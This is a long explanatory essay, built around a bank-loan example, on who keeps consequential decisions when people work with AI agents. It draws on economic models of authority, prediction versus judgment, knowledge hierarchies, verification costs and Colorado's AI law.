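# Whether people keep consequential decisions when they work with AI agents

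## What counts as a consequential decision and who makes it

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it and acts through software tools, such as a database or a payment system, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. Earlier AI systems mostly answered one request at a time, and a person decided what to do with each answer. Because agents carry out whole stretches of work, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have begun to argue about who makes the consequential decisions when people work with them.

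Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the person and the agent traded about four turns. Each prompt from the person set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred, in which the agent read files, edited code and ran commands. Anthropic sells the product and did the counting itself, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. To sort out who decided what, the paper separates planning decisions from execution decisions, a distinction that is useful well beyond programming. A planning decision is a choice of what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. An execution decision is a choice of how to carry out the plan, down to which file to change.

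A consequential decision is one that materially affects people, money or safety and is hard to reverse. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies the term to decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or compensation in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, and exempts routine matters such as scheduling. Because this list is based on subject rather than stakes, it omits an engineer's decision to restart a chemical reactor, although a wrong one could kill people. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

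### One loan application

Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. The bank's yes or no is one of several decisions it makes, and it makes the first long before the baker applies.

Someone has to set the lending goal, including how much profit the bank wants, how many defaults it will tolerate, and whether it cares about keeping small firms in town. This takes judgment, which in the economics of AI means working out how much each possible outcome of a choice is worth, for example how bad an unpaid loan is compared with turning away a good customer. Someone then writes a rule to carry out the goal, such as a minimum credit score.

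When the baker's loan application arrives, a person or an agent chooses which facts and options to show the bank. The file might contain her accounts, tax returns and credit score, and list two options, lending the full sum or refusing. If it omits that last year's loss came from a flood, or that half the sum would buy a used oven, much of the outcome is fixed before anyone chooses between the options.

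The next stage is an approval step, a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent, such as the familiar manager's signature. The signature is supposed to mean that someone has verified the agent's output, that is, checked whether it is correct and serves its purpose. The bank then carries out the decision by paying the money or sending the refusal. If the baker appeals, someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it.

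Planning decisions mostly concern the goal and the rule, and execution decisions mostly concern the payment. Choosing which facts and options to consider doesn't fit well into either category. It looks like clerical work, and a bank could hand it to an agent without feeling that it had given anything up.

A person can control any one of these stages without controlling the others. The directors may set the goal and never learn that a rule based on it turns away every firm less than three years old. The manager may sign every loan without seeing the options that the agent left out. The appeals officer has the last word, but only when a customer complains, so she never hears from a baker who accepts a refusal. She also doesn't review loans that the bank should have refused, because nobody appeals against an approval.

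In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the role of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay. SCHUFA produced the score, and the bank formally decided on the loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law, provided that the lender draws strongly on it. A 2023 commentary in Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, finds it less than clear that a score can be a decision at all, and points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. On the judges' reasoning, the same score would presumably not count as a decision at a bank whose staff often departed from it, so who decided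 depends on how people use a recommendation, regardless of who has formal authority.

Colorado's act similarly covers a system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending". It exempts tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. This exemption seems to cover a summary that leaves out the flood.

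### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed the theory behind such cases long before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information, and that a sensible boss will give it up.

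The model has a boss and a subordinate who must pick one project from several that look alike at first. At least one of the projects is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss can study the projects, and she learns their payoffs with probability *E*; the more she studies, the higher *E* and the higher the cost to her. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends *his* favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. She cannot tell whether he has picked the project she would have picked. But *αB* is more than nothing, and a blind choice of her own would probably turn out worse, so she signs. Her expected payoff is

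*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·αB* − the cost of studying.

The boss has formal authority over every decision, but the subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. Suppose, for illustration, that she knows enough to decide on one file in five (*E* = 0.2) and he knows enough on nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). She then chooses in 20% of cases, he chooses in 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act.

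The boss should study until further effort would outweigh its benefit, which is proportional to (1 − *αe*)·*B*. This benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and better aligned with her. When *α* and *e* are both 0.5, becoming informed is worth three quarters of *B* to her. When both are 0.95, it is worth less than a tenth. She therefore has less reason to check a better subordinate, and more of the real authority passes to him. Overload also shifts authority to subordinates, because a boss with many of them has to divide her attention. *E* falls for each one, and in the paper's words she "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

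The same reasoning applies when the subordinate is an AI agent. The agent has processed every page of the baker's file and of sixty others, while the manager has only an afternoon to review them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off.

If *α* is close to 1, this is hardly a loss, since the manager gets nearly the loans she would have chosen and has her afternoon free. It becomes a problem when the agent's recommendations serve her aims less well than she believes, because she has stopped collecting the information she would need to notice.

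A human subordinate's interests may diverge from the boss's because of his career or his wish for an easy life. Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, attributes the divergence in AI models to their vendors. Vendors train the models towards values they have chosen, and a bank that buys the service can neither inspect nor renegotiate those choices. Park gave 20 two-option business scenarios to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For Meta's model, he could compare versions from before and after this training, and the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. His experiments measure what models recommend but not whether managers follow the recommendations, which real authority also depends on.

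In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss sometimes wants to lose control because a subordinate whom she rarely overrules works harder to find good projects. Overruling an AI agent does not obviously make it search any less, so this reason for not checking may not apply to AI. But managers may also approve an AI agent's proposals for a reason the model leaves out: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The boss in the model approves proposals unchecked because that is the best she can do with what she knows, whereas a manager with automation bias does so even when checking would have been worth the effort.

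Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who gives no prior approval but can stop a running project at a cost. She steps in only when the damage exceeds that cost. Many firms now run agents in roughly this way, under supervision by exception, where the agent proceeds unless a person or a rule stops it. Stopping a draft email takes almost no effort, so the person keeps most of the control. The power to reverse is worth much less for a loan that the bank has already paid out, because reversing it is expensive. The definition of a consequential decision therefore includes the cost of reversal.

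None of this changes who is accountable for the result. Park notes that managers remain responsible for decisions even when the vendor has narrowed the options. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) describe the same problem in research teams. They argue that approval is substantive only if the person who approves can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for an outcome she could not control. They do not test this conceptual framework, but its conditions are close to those in Colorado's law on "meaningful human review", which requires a trained reviewer who has the power to override the system, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. The baker could ask for such a review only after a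 refusal, and the bank would have to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### Three questions in one

"Will people keep the decisions?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether people decide at all, since a bank might let agents handle every stage from setting the rule to deciding the appeal. The second is which people decide. If three risk specialists at head office write the rule for every branch, humans are still in charge, but almost none of the bank's employees decide anything. The third is how much choice people have under a given partnership design, which is the set of rules that fix which steps the agent takes, which the person takes, and when one must consult the other. A branch manager who can reopen the file and restructure the loan has more choice than one who has ten seconds and an "approve" button. The Human Agency Scale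 is one attempt to grade such differences, from H1 (no human involvement) to H5 (human involvement essential).

Forecasts have tended to blur the three. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports a survey of experts by the Pew Research Center and Elon University in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It asked whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The pessimists pointed to powerful companies and governments with little incentive to give up control, and to ordinary people's taste for convenience. The optimists trusted in regulation and in customers who would demand control. One respondent, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University, objected to the question itself and wrote that society will ask "which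 humans are in control". The sample was not scientific, because the organisers invited people from a database of experts, and the percentages describe only those who replied. The result is best read as a record of what informed people thought before agents arrived.

Elon ran another non-scientific canvassing between December 2025 and February 2026, with 386 respondents from more than 4,000 invitations. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. In their essays, respondents worried most about the loss of human agency, and loan approvals were among their examples. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 19% thought that AI would come to "influence, guide or control"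 nearly all human activity and decisions, and a further 37% said most. The total, 56%, matches the 2022 figure only by coincidence. The two canvassings asked different questions, so the match is not evidence of stable opinion. The newer question also groups influence with control, so it would count both an agent that suggests a loan and one that grants it.

Predictions differ about who will make consequential decisions in the future. One is that people in general will keep deciding what is worth doing, and agents will do the work. Another is that only a small group of experts will keep the decisions, because they know enough to direct agents and catch their mistakes. A third is that a broad set of workers will gain decisions, because agents let them do work that used to belong to specialists or superiors. A fourth is that every human decision role is temporary, and eventually no people will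 make the decisions that matter.

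## The view that people keep the judgment and agents do the work

The case for lasting shared decisions starts with *Prediction Machines* (2018), by the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They split a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a borrower will repay. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth, as the bank did when it set its lending goal. They argue that AI makes prediction cheap, so people will use more of it, and that this makes judgment more valuable, because a prediction is of little use to someone who doesn't know what they want.

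### The lending threshold

Suppose the bank will earn 1,000 dollars if the baker repays her loan and lose 9,000 if she defaults. If *p* is the chance that she repays, the bank should lend when

1,000·*p* − 9,000·(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means when *p* is above 9,000/(1,000 + 9,000), or 90%. If the bank judges that a default would cost it only 4,000, the threshold falls to 4,000/5,000, or 80%.

Suppose the baker has an 85% chance of repaying. A bank that puts the cost of default at $9,000 expects to lose $500 by lending to her, and a bank that puts it at $4,000 expects to make $250. Both banks have the same prediction, which may be perfectly accurate, so whether she gets the loan depends only on the bank's judgment of how costly a default would be.

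An accountant can calculate part of the loss from a default. The rest depends on how much the bank minds taking a family's shop or explaining the default to its regulator. The bank also judges how much it gains from a repaid loan. It could keep the loss at 9,000 but decide that a repaid loan is worth 2,250, because a thriving bakery brings in other customers. Its threshold would then also be 80%, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters.

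With the same numbers, better prediction can make judgment more valuable. Suppose 100 firms apply and the bank knows only that 70% of such firms repay. It should refuse them all whether a default costs $4,000 or $9,000, so working out which figure is right wouldn't change its decision. Then a better model sorts the firms into 30 with a 95% chance of repaying, 40 with an 85% chance and 30 with a 25% chance. On either figure, the bank should lend to the 30 safest firms and refuse the 30 riskiest, but its decision on the other 40 depends on its judgment of what a default costs. If it assumes $4,000 when the true cost is $9,000, it will lend to them and can expect to lose $20,000. If it assumes $9,000 when the true cost is $4,000, it will refuse them and miss an expected profit of $10,000.

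If prediction keeps improving, though, judgment starts to become less valuable. A bank that knew exactly which 70 firms would repay would lend to those 70, and the cost of a default would no longer affect any of its decisions. In *Prediction versus Judgment* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly concede that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers the return to others. Nobody can predict a ten-year loan with certainty, and most choices have more than two outcomes to value, but better prediction still doesn't always make judgment more valuable.

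The economists' definition of judgment is also narrower than the everyday one. Most people would say that a loan officer who can tell which borrowers will repay has good judgment, but the economists would call that prediction. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), researchers have known since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work that even simple algorithms often predict better than experts, yet people still play a central part in most high-stakes prediction. If agents took over those predictions, people would lose a good deal of influence without losing any judgment in the economists' sense.

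### Why a firm might leave the decision with a person

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason for human authority that doesn't require people to be better at deciding. Like Aghion and Tirole, they start from the idea that people work harder to inform themselves when they can act on what they learn. In their model, a firm gives authority either to a person or to an AI whose choices match the firm's aims more closely, but it also wants the person to put effort into learning each option's payoff.

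At the bank, the choice is between an AI and a loan officer who likes to keep his customers happy. Some of the facts are not in any file. Someone has to visit the bakery to learn that last year's loss came from a flood, and only the officer can go. To see how the incentives work, give each decision a value to the bank (these numbers are purely illustrative):

| | After a visit | Without a visit |
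|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | 100 | 80 |
| The officer decides | 90 | 60 |

Given the same facts, the AI always makes a better decision than the officer. But the officer loses 5 in effort by making the visit, and he gains 10 from it only if he then makes the decision himself.

If the officer has authority, he makes the visit, because 10 is more than 5, and the bank gets 90. Suppose instead that the AI has authority and leaves a file to the officer only when it can't reach an answer, which happens one time in five. The officer has to decide whether to visit before he knows which files these will be, so a visit is worth only 2 to him on average. That is less than 5, so he stays at his desk. The bank gets 80 on four files out of five and 60 on the fifth, an average of 76. An informed AI would get the bank 100, but the officer has no reason to inform the AI once it has authority. The bank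 therefore does better when the officer has authority, even though he is the worse decider.

Athey and colleagues also find that a firm that wants effort from its staff may invest less in making the AI reliable. If the bank's AI failed to reach an answer on three files in five, a visit would be worth 6 to the officer, so he would go. If he passed on what he learned, the bank would average 94, more than under either of the other arrangements. They find that such a firm may even adopt an AI that could be biased, presumably because an officer who can't rely on its suggestions has more reason to look for himself.

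The argument holds only if the person's effort is worth having. The bank would do better without the officer if the AI could settle every file without a visit and its decisions were worth 95, or if an agent could find out about the flood, for instance by emailing the baker for her insurance claim. In the model, the AI does not replace the person in gathering facts, but agents that act through software can do some of this work. The officer is most likely to keep authority where the facts are hard to get without a person on the spot.

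There is little evidence on this question. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on technology and the design of work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, warns that giving AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation in unusual circumstances, where AI is weakest. This mechanism is plausible, but neither source establishes how often firms leave decisions with people because of it.

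A person with authority on paper can still lose real authority through overload, like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. In the slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) applies this idea to people who oversee a machine in more and more environments.

### Specifying tasks and controlling AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people and organisations stayed in charge. They expect the same with advanced AI, and they expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan goes further and predicts that most tasks will be about specification and AI control. Specification means stating what the system should do, which largely involves planning decisions, and control means keeping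 the system to that specification. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent for so large a change in what counts as work.

They are confident partly because organisations adopt technology slowly. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and self-driving cars took decades. Narayanan adds that a system can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because the job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

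They also doubt that greater machine intelligence would leave people far behind in most work. Narayanan separates three limits on human ability: computation, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. A machine that calculates further will beat any human at chess, but it has less of an advantage if a much better essay doesn't exist, or if nobody can know whether a drug works until someone runs the trial. He concludes, "Most tasks aren't like chess." Lending seems to be one of those tasks, because a bakery's survival depends partly on events that no amount of calculation can reveal. But a firm may still hand over a decision to an AI that is only about as good as its staff if the AI costs a hundredth as much.

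Radiology is their best-known example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Agents, robots, and us*, published by the McKinsey Global Institute, that the number of US radiologists instead grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on images.

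The growth in radiologist employment is good evidence against predicting what will happen to jobs solely from what AI can do. It is weaker evidence that people will keep the decisions, because a hospital can employ more radiologists while each of them accepts more of what the software suggests. Narayanan himself notes that the growth doesn't seem to come from any identified ability in which radiologists outperform AI, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, radiologists may be protected by the law, or by patients who want a doctor to be responsible, rather than by having better judgment.

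In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from gradual impacts to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection matters here because decisions can pass to agents even when adoption is slow. A bank that gives agents one more stage of lending every five years will eventually have given them all of it. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust laws and habits, but they still have to make those adjustments. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. In a later piece, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says of the fear that agents will take all our jobs, "Maybe that will happen."

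### McKinsey's skill partnerships

Yee and colleagues expect a similar division of labour inside firms, which they call a skill partnership. Agents do routine work, while people set up the problem, steer the agents, interpret the results and decide. Yee and colleagues estimate that technology already demonstrated, some of it only in laboratories, could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, but they stress that this is not a forecast of job losses. They find that about 72% of the skills employers look for are useful both in work that machines could do and in work they couldn't.

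McKinsey's partners fund the McKinsey Global Institute's research, and the institute says that no outside body commissions or funds it. The firm sells advice on the kind of redesign that the report recommends, and consultants would benefit greatly if every company had to rebuild its workflows around people and agents. This is a reason to look closely at the report's numbers, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

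The 72% figure deserves particular caution. Yee and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to link skills to work activities across about 3.4 million combinations, after testing it against a hand-built sample of 1,000. They then counted a skill as shared if neither people nor machines dominated the activities that use it. The cut-off for dominance is 55% of working time in their description of the method, but 80% of activities in the note to the chart with the 72% figure. This difference matters because a skill with 60% of its use in automatable work would belong to AI under the 55% cut-off but be shared under the 80% one. Even a reliable figure would measure which skills remain useful, not who decides. For example, a loan officer needs communication skills whether he is negotiating a loan or explaining a refusal he had no part in.

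The company cases are more informative about decisions. At a regional bank, developers each worked with 15 to 20 agents to modernise old software, and their own work moved towards planning and testing. Early results reached at most 70% code accuracy, so the developers had many errors to catch. At a technology company, one agent ranks potential customers, another contacts them, and another passes files that need human judgment to a specialist. The specialists still negotiate the deals, but the agents largely determine which customers they speak to. A utility's agents handle about 40% of its calls and resolve more than 80% of those without human involvement. The companies are anonymous, which makes the results hard to check.

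Yee and colleagues expect management to change so that agents simulate scenarios and suggest options, and people then apply judgment to them. They present this as a division in which people keep the decision. Park worried about this same arrangement. How much a manager decides under it depends on whether she can ask for an option the agents didn't suggest, and whether she knows enough to want one.

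### Whether agents can learn the judgment too

The division between human judgment and machine work would not last if agents could supply the judgment themselves. In the lending example they often could. An agent with access to the bank's records might notice that it lends to firms with more than an 80% chance of repaying and refuses the rest. If *G* is the gain from a repaid loan, *L* the loss from a default and *t* the threshold, then *t* = *L*/(*G* + *L*), and the agent can rearrange this to get

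*L* = *G*·*t*/(1 − *t*).

With a gain of 1,000 and a threshold of 80%, the loss comes to 4,000. The agent has inferred how bad the bank thinks a default is. The bank could instead write the 80% threshold into a rule. Either way, people exercise judgment once and the agent applies it to thousands of bakers.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept part of this. In *Prediction Machines* they say that a machine can learn to predict a person's judgment from enough examples, but they expect examples to run short in unusual situations. In *Prediction versus Judgment* they reserve human judgment for decisions whose objective nobody can describe well enough to code. An agent would learn little from ten years of ordinary lending about what the bank wants if the town's largest employer closes. The directors may never have considered how much they would be willing to lose to keep the high street open.

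This reply was stronger when AI learned mainly from one firm's records. An agent built on a large language model has learned from a wide range of human writing and could propose a sensible policy for a town in trouble. But it would still have to guess how much these directors care about the town, and if Park is right, the guess would partly reflect its vendor's values.

Past choices can also mislead an agent about what people value. Suppose the bank's officers regularly refused firms with an 85% chance of repaying. The agent would infer that a default costs the bank more than about $5,700. But perhaps the officers put the cost at $4,000 and wrongly believed that these firms had only a 75% chance of repaying. The agent would then mistake their error about the firms for the bank's judgment about the cost of a default, and would go on refusing good firms even if it could predict repayment perfectly.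 To distinguish the officers' judgment from their error, someone has to ask them what they were trying to do.

A written rule avoids that problem but needs upkeep. Narayanan and Kapoor describe specification and control as continuing work, because aims change and rules have effects that their writers didn't foresee. Yee and colleagues similarly expect oversight to move from checking individual outputs towards setting policies and handling exceptions. This is a good answer as long as somebody notices when the rule has gone wrong. But the problem that Athey and colleagues identified recurs here, because loan officers who no longer decide have less reason to visit bakeries, where they might have found out.

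Another answer is that some decisions should stay with people however well an agent can imitate them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* lists three limits on machines taking over all tasks. The first is comparative advantage, which means that even if machines do everything better, it can be efficient to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind. The second is that customers may prefer a human provider, and the third is that some tasks may need a person to exercise moral judgment. Comparative advantage keeps work for people, but not necessarily decisions. If an agent is ten times better than a person at setting lending policy and only twice as good at inspecting ovens, it is efficient for the agent to set the policy and the person to inspect the ovens. Only the moral limit bears directly on who decides, and it holds only if institutions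 enforce it, possibly against competitors who find it cheaper to leave people out.

The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* similarly argues that while one step of a job still requires a person, automating the other steps can make that person more valuable, but that the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. The case for lasting human judgment likewise assumes that one step, specifying what an economy should produce, stays with people. *Don't write off human labor yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites 2019 work in which the economist Anton Korinek drops this assumption and lets AI agents have demands of their own.

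Even if people keep the judgment, it may require few of them. A bank with 500 loan officers who each assess their own applicants has 500 people exercising judgment. If it moves to a single lending rule that agents apply everywhere, it needs perhaps five people to write the rule and revise it when local conditions change.

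## The view that a small group of experts keeps the decisions

A bank that replaces 500 loan officers with a single lending rule still needs someone to write the rule and handle the cases it doesn't fit. Economists have described two mechanisms that would leave this work to a small group of experts. One is that only experts can solve the problems agents can't, and the other is that only experts can tell whether an agent's work is good.

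### Problems that agents pass up

In a knowledge hierarchy, people solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. The economist Luis Garicano introduced this model of the firm in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to it.

Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing. A worker who is stuck can ask an expert, and her question costs him a fraction *h* of his working time whether or not he knows the answer. He therefore has time for

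*n* = 1/(*h*·(1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is one half, he can support about three workers who solve 40% of their problems, or ten who solve 80%. Experts earn more than workers because they can apply their knowledge to many people's problems, and the best experts pair up with the best workers, who ask the fewest questions.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can rent AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. They compare two kinds of AI. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, including working on problems and answering people's questions. The other kind can only advise, so a person has to do the work.

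The table gives the wages calculated from the model's equations when *h* is one half and knowledge is spread evenly across the population, as in the paper's charts. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Autonomous agent that solves 40% | Autonomous agent that solves 80% | Advice-only AI that solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
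| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

When the autonomous agents can solve 40% of problems, they compete with the weakest workers. The best experts also stop helping human workers and direct agents instead, so the weakest workers have to take their questions to someone less able. These workers' wages fall, while the experts' wages rise. At this level of agent ability, about a third of the population directs agents.

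Agents that solve 80% of problems can also answer questions cheaply. The people at the bottom earn slightly more than they did without AI. But a person who can solve 80% of problems is no better than an agent that anyone can rent, and his wage drops from 1.33 to 0.80. Fewer people direct agents as the agents improve, and at this level only about 6% of the population still does, with ten agents each.

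Advice-only AI has nearly the opposite effect on pay. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI and, in this example, less than they would with no AI. Ide and Talamàs prove more generally that the most knowledgeable earn more with autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable earn more with advice-only AI, as long as the AI knows enough for anyone to consult it. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a law that restricted AI to giving advice would make pay more equal but reduce output.

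The experts' advantage disappears if an agent can solve every problem, because it then has no problems to pass up to them. Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people lose from AI in that case. They also find that if computing power becomes so plentiful that there are more agents than problems worth working on, the only people with work are those who can solve problems the AI can't.

The evidence for this reorganisation is thin so far. Ide and Talamàs cite two findings, both of which they describe as anecdotal. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who work on mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and freed junior lawyers to spend time on legal analysis and clients. In a study of investment banks, junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did part of the juniors' work.

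The model is also about pay, and a highly paid expert may decide little. If agents settle 80% of the bank's loan files, the experts see only the other 20%, which may not be the ones with the most at stake. The baker's application might be easy for an agent to process even if the decision determines whether she keeps her shop.

More importantly, the model assumes that an agent can tell when it is stuck. A real agent can produce a confident but wrong analysis, and then nothing prompts it to refer the case to an expert. The expert who could have corrected the mistake won't see it unless somebody checks the agent's finished work.

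### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) centre their theory on checking. They disagree with Agrawal and his co-authors that judgment will remain the scarce human contribution, because they expect agents to learn much of it. They expect people's time for verification to stay scarce instead. For example, a manager who can judge one agent's report well can't read the reports of a hundred agents.

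They compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person check it. In the simple version of their model, these are

cost of doing = *i*/*K*

cost of checking = *w*·*t*/*S*

where *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is the amount of computing power, *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and *S* is the checker's experience. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of doing the task and leaves the cost of checking it unchanged.

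The delay *t* varies widely. A programmer finds out within moments whether her code runs, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake. An experienced lender can often see trouble coming much sooner, so experience lowers the cost of checking. But experienced people also cost more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, checking costs more in the fields that most need good checkers.

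Suppose the bank's agents produce 500 loan analyses a day, and a qualified reviewer can check 25. Checking all of them takes 20 reviewers. If the bank checks only a tenth, it needs two reviewers, and 450 decisions go through unexamined. If the agents double their output, checking everything takes 40 reviewers, and two can check only a twentieth.

Checking a tenth of the analyses still gives the reviewers a good deal of control over how the agents assess loans in general. If 4% of the analyses contain a serious error, that makes 20 a day, and two reviewers who pick 50 files at random will catch two of them on average. They will find at least one on almost nine days out of ten, so they will soon learn what the agents tend to get wrong and can have the instructions changed. But they have no say in the other 450 loans, and about 18 of those analyses contain a serious error each day.

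The expert reviewers could catch more errors by starting with the riskiest files. But if an agent picks those files, the agent determines which decisions they get to make.

The bank will pay for 20 reviewers only if it expects unchecked mistakes to cost it more than the reviewers do. If a reviewer costs $800 a day, each check costs $32. An unchecked analysis has a 4% chance of a serious error. If such an error costs the bank $500, skipping a check costs it $20 on average, so it saves money by not checking. The average rises to $40 if the error costs $1,000, and the bank will then want every file checked. The bank counts only its own losses, so the harm to a baker it wrongly refuses affects this calculation only if she can sue or a regulator can fine the bank.

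Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers where the law or the market makes failure expensive, as in health care, finance and defence, and to run agents without much checking elsewhere. This qualifies the claim that those who can check will hold the decisions. Experts would hold only the decisions that someone pays them to check, and because expertise is scarce, no qualified person would make the rest.

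Where firms do pay for checking, the theory predicts that authority will be concentrated among far fewer people. A firm might shrink to one director who sets the aims, many agents, and a few specialists who check the results and accept liability for them. The best specialists might gather in a few companies rich enough to insure other firms' agents. A bank that bought this insurance would keep its formal authority over lending, but the insurer's experts would hold much of the real authority because they could refuse to cover kinds of loans they disliked.

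Catalini and colleagues measure none of this, and they only sketch the parts about insurance and the structure of firms. Their central assumption, that the cost of checking work falls more slowly than the cost of doing it, is plausible for a ten-year loan but less so where a machine can do the check. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result. They put mathematical proofs and formally checked code at one end and open-ended research at the other. They also point out that a number like 25 files a day shouldn't be treated as fixed. How many agents one expert can oversee depends on the field, how tired she gets, and how many errors the organisation will tolerate. A bank can also raise the number by telling its reviewers to read faster.

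### Where the next experts come from

Both mechanisms take a supply of experts for granted. But most experts learned their trade by doing junior work, such as the routine loan files that banks can now give to agents. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the missing junior loop. In their model, experience grows through work and practice and shrinks as people retire and forget:

change in *S* per year = work + practice − *d*·*S*

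where *d* is the share of experience lost each year. Experience settles at the level where gains and losses balance, which is (work + practice)/*d*.

Suppose the bank loses a tenth of its experience a year and junior work adds 0.5 units, so that experience is steady at 5. If agents then take over most of the junior work, so that it adds only 0.2, experience will eventually fall to 2. Checking speed in the model is proportional to experience, so each reviewer will check 10 files a day instead of 25, and the bank will need 50 reviewers instead of 20 to cover its 500 analyses. The yearly loss is largest at the start, but after one year reviewers still check 23 or 24 files a day, so a bank that looked only at its first year's results would probably conclude that it had lost very little by not hiring juniors. After five years, reviewers check about 19.

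The experts also help to replace themselves. Whenever a reviewer corrects an agent's analysis, she creates an example that the next version can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An individual reviewer can do little about it, because the bank can hire somebody else if she refuses to record her corrections.

Firms used to have a reason to train juniors even though rivals could hire them away afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. The firm earns money while the junior learns, so it doesn't lose much if she later leaves. Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School describes the same bargain in Kellogg Insight (2026), in which a master trains an apprentice who works for a while for less than the value of what she produces. If an agent can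 review the contract for a few dollars, the firm can no longer recover the cost of training the junior by charging for her reviews.

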